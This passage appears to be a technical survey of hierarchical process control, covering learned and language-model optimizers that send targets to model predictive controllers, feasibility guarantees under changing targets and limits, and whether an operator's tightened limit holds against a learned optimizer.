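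Part of that advantage comes from the choice of targets. Studt and Schildbach built into this version the knowledge that useful targets lie near the prey, while the other two versions had to learn it from a reward that measures only time. An engineer can help a plant optimizer in a similar way by limiting it to targets near the usual operating point.

The six collisions show that the lower layer did not guarantee safety. The safety distances were soft constraints, and each predator planned its path separately.

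### Unreachable and incomplete targets

A target may be unreachable, like the column's old feed target after the steam cut, or incomplete, like a pair of purity targets that leaves the feed rate open. In both cases, the lower layer's own objective determines what the plant does. Wang, Zhou and Yang (2026) measured how much that objective matters in *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies*.

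In their design, a learned policy issues a subgoal, usually a simplified description of the next state it wants. A lower layer then solves an optimization for one step:

```
minimize    c·u + Σₖ max(θₖ·u − νₖ, 0) + l·‖u‖²
subject to  a + B·u = x̂     reach the subgoal
            limits on u and on the next state
```

Here u is the set of actions, x̂ is the subgoal, and a + B·u is the part of the next state that the subgoal describes. The first term is the ordinary running cost. Each term in the sum is zero until some combination of actions passes a threshold νₖ, and then increases linearly. The last term is small and keeps the solution unique. To handle unreachable subgoals, the designers add an error ε to the first constraint and a cost on ε to the objective. The lower layer then misses the subgoal by the amount that minimizes the new objective.

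The researchers chose θ and ν by inverse optimization. They ran a long-horizon MPC offline, recorded a small set of its decisions, and searched for the values that would make those decisions close to optimal. They then compared the hierarchy using the learned objective with the same hierarchy using the original one-step cost, and treated the long-horizon MPC's performance as the best achievable.

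The first task was to move self-driving taxis between districts to meet demand. The policy chose how many idle taxis each district should have, and many different sets of trips can produce the same distribution. With the original objective, the fleet earned 33,406, or 93.5% of the long-horizon MPC's 35,725. With the learned objective, it earned 35,019, or 98%. The learned objective also produced trips closer to the MPC's, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.477 for the original (1 means the same direction). Adding a conventional quadratic cost for the end state, also fitted to MPC behaviour, gave only 33,431, so the form of the objective mattered as well as the data.

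The second task was steering a small robot past obstacles to a goal. The robot took 9.14 seconds with the original lower-level objective and 4.40 seconds with the learned one. The long-horizon MPC took 3.50 seconds. A network that controlled the robot directly, without a lower optimizer, took 7.60 seconds, which was faster than the hierarchy with the original objective.

In the third task, warehouses supplied shops, and the method's estimates included the penalties for missing a subgoal. The method earned a reward of 9,442, about 83% of the 11,335 earned by the long-horizon MPC, the best controller. The gap between them was much larger than in the taxi task.

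Wang and colleagues changed the whole objective at once, so their results don't separate the effects of unreachable subgoals from those of incomplete ones. The lower layer plans only one step, which makes it more like an MPC's target calculation than its main optimization problem. It is also much faster as a result, taking 0.025 seconds per taxi decision compared with 1.44 seconds for the long-horizon MPC.

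The constraints were the same with either objective, and only the quality of the result differed. So when an operator restricts a variable, the lower layer can respect the new limit and still handle the rest of the plant badly. The risk is probably greater if engineers fitted that layer's weights to demonstrations recorded under the old limits. Control theory treats the conditions under which an MPC can always find some answer to an unreachable target separately from the quality of that answer.

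### A language model that chooses modes

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, put a language model in the upper layer. One of their two tasks is a virtual power plant, a set of energy devices that a controller dispatches as if they were one plant. It has solar panels, a battery, electric-vehicle chargers and building cooling. (The other task controls motorway entry ramps with a threshold rule beneath the language model instead of an optimizer.)

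Every 30 minutes the model receives a text description of current measurements, recent trends, forecasts, prices and limits, and picks a conservative, balanced or proactive mode for each of the four devices. Every five minutes an MPC re-plans the next hour, with constraints that include on/off choices, and applies the first step of the plan. If the model's output is malformed during a test, the previous modes stay in force for one more interval.

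Each mode changes a few numbers in the MPC's problem. The solar mode sets whether the MPC reduces the solar forecast by 35%, 25% or 10%. The vehicle and cooling modes set penalty weights. The battery mode sets a reserve level and caps the discharge rate at 70%, 85% or 100% of the physical maximum. In the battery mode, the language model therefore sets a limit, but it can only tighten the physical one.

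The MPC treats physical limits, such as power ratings and the battery's charge range of 20% to 90%, as hard constraints, and the contracted cap on grid imports, the indoor temperature range and the vehicles' energy needs as soft ones. He and colleagues explain that the site's base load alone can exceed the import cap, so a hard cap would sometimes leave the MPC with no solution. Importing beyond the cap carries a penalty of 8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with an electricity price of at most about 1.25 yuan, so the MPC will exceed the cap only when other penalties are also high or it has no other choice.

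The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 150 scenarios in a simple simulator, then tested it on 300 new ones in a more detailed simulator of the electrical network. One third of the test scenarios resembled training, one third combined conditions in ways the training set left out, and one third had larger forecast errors. The table gives the average operating cost.

| Upper layer | Familiar conditions | New combinations | Larger errors | Overall |
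|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, MPC with fixed settings | 32,784 | 33,888 | 35,843 | 34,172 |
| None, network controls devices directly | 35,077 | 37,424 | 40,947 | 37,816 |
| One set of modes all day | 32,985 | 34,052 | 35,796 | 34,278 |
| Small network trained to choose modes | 32,184 | 33,237 | 35,125 | 33,515 |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 34,822 | 36,542 | 39,265 | 36,876 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 31,938 | 32,584 | 33,516 | 32,679 |

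The fine-tuned model cut costs by 4.4% compared with the MPC alone, and the small network cut them by 1.9%. Without training on the task, Qwen3-8B raised costs by 7.9%, and two larger language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised them by about 3%. The same MPC enforced the same physical limits in all these runs, so poor targets from the upper layer raised costs and reduced comfort but could not overcharge the battery.

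The operating cost in the table is the electricity bill plus penalties for exceeding the import cap, for uncomfortable temperatures and for uncharged vehicles. A lower total could come from a lower bill or from fewer violations, and the two matter differently to an operator who has just tightened the cap.

The ranking also depended on the simulator. In the simple simulator, the small network had the lowest cost, at 30,685 against 30,942 for the fine-tuned language model. In the detailed simulator, the small network's cost was 9.2% higher and the language model's was 5.6% higher, which reversed their order. This is a reason for caution about results from agents that trained and ran on the same simulated plant, such as those for air separation.

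### Which limits changed during the tests

No limits, including those on temperature, changed in the air separation and gas-compression studies. The jump in gas flow was a disturbance. The pursuit game also kept its safety distances and its limits on speed and acceleration constant.

Studt and Schildbach changed one restriction on the learned layer. They trained the policy with a target region of 10 metres around each prey, then tested it in the third layout with regions between 5 and 15 metres. The predators caught all the prey in 99.5% of episodes, in 78.6 steps on average, with five collisions in 1,000 episodes. Because the policy's output is a fraction of the radius, the same output produced a different target when the radius changed, and the MPC handled these targets. This resembles an operator narrowing the range of targets an optimizer may send, but it does not test a change in the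 MPC's own constraints.

In the taxi task, one bound changed constantly because passenger trips on a route cannot exceed the current requests. These changes came from ordinary demand, which the system had encountered throughout training. No part of the fleet was restricted while the policy was running.

The virtual power plant experiment comes closest to testing a changed limit. Its import cap differed between scenarios, and the model's text input included the cap and the remaining headroom. The test set included new combinations of conditions, such as a cloudy afternoon with a tight cap. On those scenarios, costs were still 3.8% lower with the fine-tuned model than with the MPC alone. This is reasonable evidence that a learned layer can work with a limit it observes and has seen vary. As He and colleagues describe it, though, the cap varies between scenarios, so the model never had to react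 to a cap lowered partway through one.

These tests are easier with a constant limit than with an override. A policy trained above an MPC gradually finds targets that earn high reward under the limits in force, and it gets no extra reward for targets the MPC cannot reach. Few violations at the end of training can therefore mean either that the MPC enforces the limits well or that the policy rarely sets targets that would test them. An override rules out the second explanation, because the old targets may no longer fit the new limits.

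The start of training is more informative on this point because an untrained policy sends nearly arbitrary targets. In the pursuit game, the target-setting version started with a much higher reward than the other two, even in the layout where a collision ends the episode with the maximum penalty. The nearly arbitrary targets evidently did not cause constant collisions. This supports the claim that a lower layer can handle targets that don't suit the current limits, at least when the MPC predicts those limits well and the task has simple dynamics.

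The evidence applies fairly well to an override for hard limits on manipulated variables. It applies less well for soft limits on controlled variables, because a distant target can push the plant past them, and hardly at all for requirements like the air separation unit's end-of-day tank level.

A direct test would be easy to run on the same simulated plant, but none of the five studies included one. At noon, the experimenter would cut the air compressor's maximum flow from 50 to 45 moles a second, give the new limit to the MPC but not to the agent, and record the temperature difference, the final tank level and the electricity bill. The agent's 17 observations contain no limits, so its only sign of the cut would be a tank that fills more slowly than usual. A second agent, trained with the compressor limit as an eighteenth observation that varies from day to day, would show how much of any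 loss comes from the missing information.

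## Which guarantees hold when a target or a limit changes

For decades, control theorists have studied what happens to an MPC when its target suddenly changes, which is close to the question that the five experiments left open. They have proved that a suitably designed MPC can always find moves that stay within the limits, whatever target it receives. But the proofs assume fixed limits, and an operator's override changes the limits.

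### The steady state closest to the request

The target calculation can combine prices with requested values. When the optimizer sends only CV targets, the calculation reduces to finding the closest steady state that the plant can hold:

```
minimize    V(y_s − y_r)

subject to  x_s = A·x_s + B·u_s        the plant no longer moves
            y_s = C·x_s + D·u_s        the CVs at that steady state
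            (x_s, u_s) within σ × the limits,   σ just below 1
```

The matrices A, B, C and D form a linear model of the plant, and x is the plant's internal state. The offset cost V is zero when the CVs match the request y_r and grows as they move away from it, usually as a weighted square. The target gap is the difference between y_r and the resulting y_s.

The weights in V determine which steady state counts as closest. Suppose the sum of two CVs cannot exceed 10, and the optimizer sets targets of 7 and 5. With equal weights, the calculation returns 6 and 4. If the first CV has nine times the weight of the second, it returns 6.8 and 3.2.

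The factor σ keeps the steady state slightly inside the limits, because a plant resting exactly on a limit can get stuck there. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unstable plant that follows x(next) = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1. At x = 1, u = −1 holds the plant in place and any other allowed input makes x grow, so the plant can never move back down.

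A request may also have no matching steady state because the plant has fewer MVs than CVs. Such a plant can reach only some combinations of CV values, even when no limit interferes. Once an operator fixes the reflux, the column has fewer MVs than CVs, so the target calculation will probably miss at least one of its three CV targets.

### How a new target can leave an MPC without a solution

An MPC may fail to find a path to a new target even if the plant can hold that target. The failure comes from a condition that designers add to guarantee recursive feasibility, meaning that a problem solvable now will be solvable at every later step. An MPC plans only N steps ahead, so a plan could respect every limit for those steps and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. To prevent this, designers require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple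 fixed control law would keep the plant within its limits forever.

*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) sets out the standard result that if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the plant never breaks a limit and converges to the target. The problem stays solvable because, at each new step, the controller can take its previous plan, drop the move it has already made, and add a final move from a fixed control law, which gives a plan that respects the limits.

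The terminal set surrounds the target, so it moves when the target moves. *Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (Skibik, Liao-McPherson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method on the plant x(next) = x + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1, u must stay between −0.25 and 0.25, and the controller plans two steps ahead. In a simplified version, the plan must end exactly on the target. Starting from x = 0, the plant can move at most 0.5 in two steps, so a target of 0.4 is feasible. A target of 0.8 leaves the problem without a solution, even though the plant could hold 0.8 indefinitely once there.

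A four-step plan would reach 0.8, but longer plans take more computation, and the required length depends on the size of the change. In an example that Limon, Alvarado and colleagues give in *Robust tube-based MPC for tracking of constrained linear systems with additive disturbances* (2010), the controller must plan six steps instead of two after one change of target, and from another starting point even six are too few. They also point out that the terminal set can become invalid, because a region that is safe around the old target may, once shifted to the new one, contain states from which the fixed law would break a limit.

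Qin and Badgwell summarize commercial products with an industrial problem that has no terminal set. The target appears only in the cost, so changing it cannot make the problem unsolvable. But the standard guarantee requires a terminal set, so it doesn't apply. According to Köhler and colleagues, a controller without a terminal set can still have guarantees if it plans far enough ahead and the plant satisfies certain conditions. An engineer would have to check those conditions for each plant.

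### MPC with an artificial reference

Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, solved the problem by letting the controller choose its own intermediate target. The tutorial *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* by Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024) presents the method in this form, with the weights simplified here:

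```
minimize    Σ (k = 0 … N−1)  [ Q·(x_k − x_a)² + R·(u_k − u_a)² ]
            + P·(x_N − x_a)²  +  V(y_a − y_r)

subject to  x_0 = the current state
            x_k+1 = A·x_k + B·u_k
            (x_k, u_k) within the limits
            (x_a, u_a) a steady state within σ × the limits
            (x_N, x_a, u_a) in the terminal set
```

The new decision variables x_a and u_a describe a steady state called the artificial reference, and y_a gives the CVs there. The Q, R and P terms penalize the plant's deviation from the artificial reference. The offset cost V penalizes the deviation of y_a from the request, y_r, so the same optimization also calculates the target.

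The terminal set now contains pairs of a final state and an artificial reference. A pair belongs to the set if the fixed law u = K(x − x_a) + u_a would take the plant from that state to that reference without breaking a limit. A simpler version requires the plan to end exactly at the artificial reference, x_N = x_a, and needs no precomputed set. In their 2024 report, Limon and colleagues say that the version with a set works from more starting states and performs better.

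The example has two state variables that behave roughly like a position and a speed. The position must stay between −5 and 5, and the controller plans three steps ahead. The plant is at position 0.6, moving at 2.3 per step towards a target at 4.9, when the target changes to −4.9. An ordinary MPC has no solution because the plant cannot brake, turn round and reach the new target in three steps. The new controller first keeps 4.9 as its artificial reference and brakes. After one step the plant is at 2.65, further from the new target than before, and the artificial reference has moved to 4.5. The artificial reference then moves to −4.9 over the following steps, and the plant follows it.

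#### The two theorems

The theorems apply to a linear plant that the model describes exactly and whose state the controller can measure. The limits are hard and fixed, and they form a convex region with flat sides. The normal operating point lies inside that region.

By the recursive feasibility theorem, if the problem has a solution now and the controller applies the first move of that solution, the problem will have a solution at the next step for any requested target y_r. The proof again shifts the previous plan by one step and keeps the old artificial reference. The shifted plan remains valid because y_r does not appear in any of the constraints. Krupa and colleagues require only that the solution satisfy the constraints, not that it be optimal, so the guarantee holds even if the solver stops early with a suboptimal plan that satisfies them.

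The convergence theorem needs several more assumptions about the design:

- The controller plans at least as many steps as it would need to steer the plant to any state if there were no limits.
- The weights Q and R penalize movement in every part of the state, at least indirectly.
- The fixed law with gain K stabilizes the plant, and the terminal weight P is large enough to account for the cost of following that law after the plan ends.
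- The terminal set has the property described above.
- The offset cost V is convex, is zero only when the request is met exactly, and has a single lowest point among the reachable steady states.

If the problem also has a solution at the start, the plant is stable, always respects its limits, and converges to the reachable steady state with the lowest offset cost. That steady state is the requested one if the plant can reach it, and otherwise the closest one. In the 2008 test, Limon and colleagues requested 4.95, then −5.5, then 2 from a plant that could hold values between −4.95 and 4.95. The plant reached 4.95 and 2, and went to the closest admissible steady state when asked for −5.5.

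Later work adds a rate of convergence. *Transient Performance of MPC for Tracking* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, the distance to the desired steady state shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

The feasibility theorem is valuable for a learned optimizer because it holds wherever the target comes from. Even if an untrained network sent random targets, the MPC would still have a solution at every step and keep the plant within its limits. The convergence theorem is less helpful because it assumes a constant target. If a network sends a new target every five minutes to a column that takes an hour to settle, the column may never settle, although it will stay within its limits.

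The optimizer might also send a whole trajectory, for instance to follow hourly electricity prices. Batkovic, Ali and colleagues (2021) proved in *Model Predictive Control with Infeasible Reference Trajectories* that when the plant cannot follow the requested trajectory exactly, an ordinary tracking MPC brings it to a neighbourhood of the best trajectory it can follow. The plant converges to the best trajectory itself only if engineers build the terminal conditions around it, which generally means calculating that trajectory first.

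#### What the method costs

An artificial reference can make the controller respond more slowly than an ordinary MPC. Even when the target is within easy reach, the controller may aim for a point partway there, because doing so makes the tracking terms smaller. Krupa and colleagues note that designers can remove this effect by making the offset cost grow in proportion to the distance from the target, with a steep enough slope.

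In return, the controller works from many more starting states, because its plan can end at a steady state other than the requested one. It can start from any steady state strictly inside the limits. An operator who has been running the column by hand at an unusual steady state can therefore switch on the MPC without first bringing the column near the optimizer's target.

Real plants do not match their models exactly. The 2010 version by Limon and colleagues plans with tighter limits to leave a safety margin for disturbances of bounded size. A second feedback law keeps the plant close to the plan. For every disturbance within the bound, the plant stays within the original limits and converges to a neighbourhood of the target. Limon and colleagues tested this controller on a laboratory plant with four connected tanks.

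### Reference governors

An artificial reference requires changing the MPC's optimization problem, which may be impractical if a vendor supplied the controller. A reference governor instead adjusts the requested target before it reaches an existing controller. Krupa and colleagues trace the idea of an artificial reference back to reference governors.

*Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes the governor as an add-on that monitors the requested setpoint and replaces it with a safe one when necessary. The simplest kind moves from the previous setpoint v towards the request:

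```
v(new) = v(old) + κ·(y_r − v(old)),    0 ≤ κ ≤ 1
```

At each step the governor chooses the largest κ for which the plant would stay within its limits forever if v(new) were held constant. With κ = 1 the governor applies the request unchanged, and with κ = 0 it keeps the old setpoint. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) uses κ = 0 to prove that the limits always hold. The old setpoint was safe at the previous step, so it is still safe now, and the governor always has a safe choice. The more general command governor searches in all directions for the safe setpoint closest to the request, not just along the line between the old setpoint and the request.

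The target calculation checks only whether the plant could rest at 0.8, while a governor also checks whether the plant can get there safely from its current state.

Skibik and colleagues designed their feasibility governor for a controller that is already an MPC. The governor sends the MPC the target closest to the requested one for which the MPC's problem has a solution. In the simplified two-step example, with the plant at x = 0 and a request of 0.8, the governor first sends 0.5, the furthest point within reach. Once the plant moves to 0.25, the governor sends 0.75, and once the plant moves to 0.5, the governor can send 0.8. Skibik and colleagues prove that the MPC's problem remains solvable, that the limits hold, and that, if the request is constant, the governor's output reaches the closest admissible value in a finite number of steps.

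The governor needs a precomputed description of every combination of state and target for which the MPC has a solution. Skibik and colleagues warn that computing it can become intractable even for moderately sized systems. For a controller with dozens of variables, the artificial reference is probably more practical, particularly in the simple version that requires x_N = x_a. The description also depends on the limits, so when an operator changes one, the governor uses an outdated description until someone recomputes it.

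### When the operator changes a limit

All these proofs depend on an earlier choice remaining valid, so that the MPC can fall back on its previous plan and the governor on its previous setpoint. After an operator tightens a limit, the old plan and setpoint may both violate the new limit.

A similar problem arises when the model changes during operation. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) warns that a setpoint safe under the previous model may be unsafe under the current one. The classical governor can only choose between the old setpoint and the request, so its fallback of keeping the old setpoint then fails.

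#### A limit lowered below the current state

Suppose a CV follows

```
x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u,    0 ≤ u ≤ 10
```

Each step closes a tenth of the gap between x and u, so if u stays constant, x eventually settles at u. The plant is at rest with x = u = 8, and the upper limit on x is 9. The operator then lowers the limit to 7.

The plant can rest at 7, or slightly below if σ is less than 1, so the target calculation returns that value. But the next value of x will be 7.2 + 0.1u, which is 7.2 even with u = 0. If the limit is hard, no move satisfies it, so the MPC's problem has no solution.

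If the controller applies u = 0 anyway, x falls to 7.2. It can fall to 6.48 at the next step, so the problem has a solution again. In the form that Krupa and colleagues use, the limits also apply to the current state, so the problem is still unsolvable at 7.2 and becomes solvable one step later.

The outcome depends on what the controller does while it has no solution. If its software holds the last move, u stays at 8 and so does x. The problem then remains unsolvable at every later step, and the plant stays above the new limit until somebody intervenes. The theorem does not help because it guarantees a solution at the next step only if there is one now.

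#### Other limit changes that break the guarantee

A new limit can cause the same trouble even when it is well above the current value. In the example with position and speed, the plant is at 0.6 and moving at 2.3 per step. Even with the strongest possible braking, it passes 2.65 and 3.95 and gets as far as 4.5. If the operator cuts the position limit from 5 to 4 while the plant is at 0.6, the plant will exceed the new limit whatever the controller does. A reactor temperature that keeps climbing after the heat has been reduced poses a similar problem.

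A tighter limit on an MV can also leave the problem unsolvable if the MPC has a hard limit on how fast that MV can move. If the steam flow is 12 tonnes an hour and can change by at most 0.5 per step, the controller needs four steps to bring it down to a new maximum of 10. If both limits are hard, the problem has no solution at first.

Fixing an MV by setting its upper and lower limits equal causes a different problem. The proofs assume that the region inside the limits has some width in every direction, but it now has none in the direction of the fixed MV. Engineers can restore this assumption by treating the MV as a measured disturbance. They then have to recheck the other assumptions, because a control law and terminal set designed for three MVs may not work with two.

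In the version for disturbances, narrowing a range can also leave too little room for the safety margin. If disturbances can move a temperature by 2 degrees in either direction, the controller plans within a range that is 2 degrees narrower at each end. If an operator reduces the allowed range to a width of 3 degrees, the controller has no temperatures left to plan for, because the margins take up 4 degrees.

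#### When the guarantee survives

Relaxing a limit preserves recursive feasibility because the old plan still satisfies the new limit. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) gives a proof of this type. Its constraints change as new information arrives, but each updated set of permitted states contains the previous one.

*Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) states a similar condition for constraints that the controller discovers only during operation, such as moving obstacles. New information must never make a constraint stricter at any point on the predicted path. A robot can satisfy this by starting with a cautious overestimate of where an obstacle might go and narrowing it later. The operator's cut of the limit from 9 to 7 violates the condition. The old plan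 kept x at 8, which is 1 above the new limit.

Engineers could meet the condition by designing the controller for the strictest limit an operator might enter. The plant would then always run below 7, even on days when 9 was acceptable, and would lose much of the profit from running close to the limit.

Batkovic and colleagues also assume that the system has a known safe set, where it can stay indefinitely while satisfying every constraint, including those it has not discovered yet. They observe that engineers often make this assumption for systems that are stable at rest. A process unit may have a comparable standby condition, but this helps only if the condition satisfies the operator's new limits and the plant can reach it without violating them.

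The guarantee still holds after a limit is tightened if the problem has a solution from the current state under the new limit and the controller has a terminal set that matches that limit. The theorem then applies again from the moment of the change, with the new limit in place of the old one. In the version that requires x_N = x_a, there is no terminal set to recompute, so the software only has to change one number in the constraints.

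### Slack and gradual tightening

The usual remedy is to make the CV limit soft. In the example, the controller then has a solution with a slack of at least 0.2 at the first step, but it can no longer guarantee that the plant never crosses the limit.

Suppose the controller plans one step at a time and penalizes deviations from u = 7, the value that would hold x at the new limit. It minimizes R(u − 7)² + T·s², where s is the slack. With T = 100R, the best first move is u = 2.5, which brings x to 7.45 instead of the lowest possible value, 7.2. Over the next two steps x falls to 7.20 and then 7.09, and it keeps approaching 7 from above. The operator's limit has an effect, but x approaches it more slowly than it could.

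If the penalty is instead proportional to the slack, T·s, and T is at least 140R, the controller applies u = 0 at the first step, and x falls to 7.2. At the second step, x reaches exactly 7. With a large enough weight, a proportional penalty produces a violation only when the hard-constrained problem has no solution. The virtual power plant experiment used this kind of penalty on excess grid imports.

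The farther the controller's target lies beyond the limit, the larger the weight must be. In the earlier example with a target of 10 and a soft limit of 8, a proportional penalty holds the plant at 8 if T is at least 4R. With a target of 20, T must be at least 24R. A weight that worked for an ordinary optimizer may therefore be too small for a learned one that sometimes sends extreme targets, unless the target calculation replaces those targets first.

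The alternative is to keep the limit hard but lower it in stages. In the example, the controller can always reduce x by 10% in one step. If each new limit is at least 0.9 times the previous one, the problem has a solution from any state that the previous limit allowed. The software could therefore lower the limit from 9 to 8.1, then 7.29, then 7. Because x is 8, the software could also do this in two stages, lowering the limit to 7.2 and then 7.

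Software could find the stages automatically by applying the governor's formula to the limit instead of the setpoint:

```
L(new) = L(old) + κ·(L_operator − L(old)),    0 ≤ κ ≤ 1
```

At each step, the software would choose the largest κ for which the MPC has a solution. In the example, κ is 0.9 at the first step, which gives a limit of 7.2, and 1 at the second. With several CVs, the software would also need a rule for dividing the temporary violations among their limits.

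The MPC should have the whole schedule from the start. If its prediction uses 7.2 for the next step and 7 for every step after that, no later update makes a constraint stricter than predicted. The schedule then meets Batkovic and colleagues' condition for constraints that change during operation, and the controller regains recursive feasibility as long as the first problem has a solution. If the software sends the schedule one stage at a time, the controller does not have the same guarantee, because a plant with more inertia than this one may be unable to meet the next stage when it arrives.

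Lowering the limit in stages lets the plant run above the operator's limit for a while. That is acceptable if the operator lowered the limit to reduce wear on a pump. If the limit protects against an immediate hazard, only the fastest possible schedule is acceptable, and the plant also needs protection that does not depend on the MPC. In either case, the console should show both the limit the operator entered and the limit the MPC is currently enforcing.

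## The argument that an operator's limit is safe under this design

With slack, a limit that tightens in stages, or a terminal set that matches the new limit, engineers can close most of the gaps in the feasibility proofs. That leaves room for a serious argument that an operator can restrict one variable and keep the learned optimizer running:

1. Every command from the optimizer passes through the MPC.
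2. The operator's limit is one of the MPC's limits, and it is binding.
3. The MPC's problem has a solution at every step, whatever target the optimizer sends.
4. Every variable that matters for safety is among those the MPC limits.
5. The MPC's model is accurate in the region where the limit and the targets together drive the plant.

Therefore, the optimizer cannot defeat the override.

On these premises, the optimizer can influence the plant only by changing the target in the MPC's problem. For any target, the MPC finds moves that it predicts will keep the plant within the operator's limit. If its model is accurate, the real plant will stay within the limit too. The MPC also limits everything else that matters for safety, so it cannot meet the operator's limit by creating a hazard elsewhere.

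The argument is appealing largely because none of its premises depends on how good the optimizer is. Engineers cannot easily inspect a neural network, but they can check a controller whose whole problem can be written on one page. On the distillation column with hard purity limits, a steam limit of 10 tonnes an hour holds the feed at 50. If a faulty network sent a feed target of 600 instead of 60, the feed would still settle at 50.

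The reasoning is sound, but each premise is true in some plants and false in others.

### Commands that go around the MPC

*The Secret Ingredient to Process Optimization* (Buenemann, 2025) describes a petroleum-coke kiln that had no MPC. Imubit's learned controller writes setpoints for air, natural gas and rotation speed directly to the regulators, and it also manages the safe operating limits. If an operator lowers the burning zone's maximum temperature, no MPC enforces the new value. Buenemann also describes a large refiner where the learned controller worked through the existing MPC. So whether the first premise holds for this product depends on the site.

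A defender can fairly answer that the kiln is a different design. The argument is harder to defend for units that mix the two routes. For example, an operator may cap the column's reflux at 40 tonnes an hour in the MPC while the learned controller writes the reflux setpoint directly. The learned controller can then write a setpoint of 44, and the MPC will treat the reflux as a measured disturbance and adjust the steam accordingly. Engineers can fix this by putting the cap in the control system below both layers, where it applies to setpoints from any source. This works for any MV, but not for a CV such as impurity, which has no setpoint that software could cap.

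The first premise must also exclude optimizers that change the MPC itself. In the earlier one-variable example, a learned layer that halved a penalty weight moved the plant further past a soft limit without sending any unusual target. The argument covers an optimizer that sends targets. If an optimizer sends weights or limits, the argument covers it only if engineers fix the range of values it may send.

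### Limits that give way

An operator who enters a new limit at the console cannot tell from the number whether it is hard or soft. In the same one-variable example, with a soft limit of 8 and the original weights, raising the target from 10 to 20 moves the plant from 8.2 to 9.2.

The defender can reasonably reply that a target calculation would replace the 20 with 8 before the controller planned any moves, and that a large enough proportional penalty would hold the plant at 8 even without that step. The plant would then violate the limit only when no set of moves could prevent it. No controller can guarantee more for a CV that depends on the feed, so it seems reasonable to count such a limit as binding.

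Some MPCs use slack even where safety is the purpose of the design. Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, simulated a reactor that makes polystyrene. They set the MPC's reactor temperature limits at 323.5 and 326 kelvin and included slack variables so that its optimization problem always had a solution. In two of the three test scenarios, the reported temperatures were between about 321 and 322.5 kelvin, below the lower limit. A cool reactor is not a runaway risk, and the published settings may contain an error, but a hard limit would have ruled out these temperatures.

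An operator can also set the limit in the wrong layer. Imubit's *Unlock new value* describes operators constraining the neural network to their own bounds in real time to allow "safe and compliant" operation. According to Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, operators can change the controller's constraints and move limits within ranges set by engineers. A limit set there restricts the learned controller, but the MPC keeps its old limit unless somebody also links the new one to it. The network would then stop sending steam targets above 10, but the MPC could still raise the steam to 11.5 to keep the products pure when a heavy feed arrived.

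### Limits that no target can satisfy

The third premise has the strongest theory behind it, since an MPC with an artificial reference stays solvable for any target. An ordinary tracking MPC lacks this property, and Köhler and colleagues note that its references often change unpredictably because the unit that generates them, which may use artificial intelligence, works independently of the controller.

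Even with an artificial reference, operators' entries can leave the MPC's optimization problem without a solution. Suppose the tank that supplies the column is nearly full, so one operator fixes the feed at 60 tonnes an hour. Later, another operator cuts the steam limit to 10 tonnes an hour because the reboiler is fouling. The column needs 0.2 tonnes of steam per tonne of feed to keep both products pure, which comes to 12 tonnes an hour. If the purity limits are hard, the problem has no solution, whatever target the optimizer sets.

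The operators still need the controller to do something sensible, even though a defender could say that the conclusion holds because the optimizer is not at fault. One remedy is for the software to test the proposed limit in the target calculation before accepting it, and to show the second operator that the steam limit conflicts with the fixed feed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly recommends, in its guidance on control systems, that designers prevent or verify operator commands that might make a protective system act.

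Softening the purity limits also restores a solution, but the controller can then violate them. Engineers cannot make every limit hard and also guarantee a solution after every limit change. Industrial controllers usually have hard MV limits and soft CV limits, which protects the steam limit but may let purity violate its limits.

### Safety requirements outside the MPC

An MPC can enforce only the limits in its optimization problem. In the air separation study, the required final tank level was part of the agent's reward instead, and the agent missed it while the MPC kept the temperature difference within its limits. An operator who wanted a larger reserve by midnight would have had no setting for it.

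Engineers could turn a distant requirement into a limit that applies at every moment. Suppose the air separation unit can add at most 5 moles a second to the tank, or 18,000 moles an hour. To hold 1,728,000 moles at hour 24, the tank must satisfy:

```
level at hour h  ≥  1,728,000 − 18,000 × (24 − h)
```

The minimum stock is 1,368,000 moles at hour 4 and 1,548,000 at hour 14. An MPC can enforce this rising minimum even if it predicts only an hour ahead. If the operator requires more stock at midnight, the minimum is higher at every hour.

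In the reactor study, Marques and Alvarez placed a safety requirement in the upper layer deliberately. They began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or concentration were higher or lower than intended. They then combined three quantities in a safety index, which had to stay at or below 320:

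```
S = 200·(T/323.5)² + 100·(T_c/305.2)² + 25·(η/3.89)²  ≤  320
```

T is the reactor temperature, T_c is the cooling jacket temperature and η is the product viscosity. The divisors are the values at the usual steady state, where the index is 325, so the limit forces the plant to run at a different operating point. A conventional real-time optimizer enforces the index about once an hour, and the MPC beneath it runs every few minutes with limits on T and η only. If T and η are at the top of their ranges and the jacket is at its usual temperature, the index is about 331.6. The MPC can therefore satisfy both of its limits while the plant is well past the safety threshold.

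In the simulations, when the feed temperature rose by 4 kelvin, the reactor reached about 331.5 kelvin without the controller and stayed at about 321 kelvin with it. This is evidence that the control structure as a whole helps, but it doesn't show what the safety index contributes, because Marques and Alvarez did not test the structure without the index. If a learned optimizer replaced the upper layer and the index became a penalty in its reward, the MPC would still not enforce the index.

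A limit can also disappear during operation. Suppose the column's pressure-drop transmitter fails and the operator takes that CV out of service. The MPC no longer enforces the pressure-drop limit that guarded against flooding, but the optimizer may still send a high feed target. The MPC can then raise the feed until the column floods, while still keeping steam within the operator's limit.

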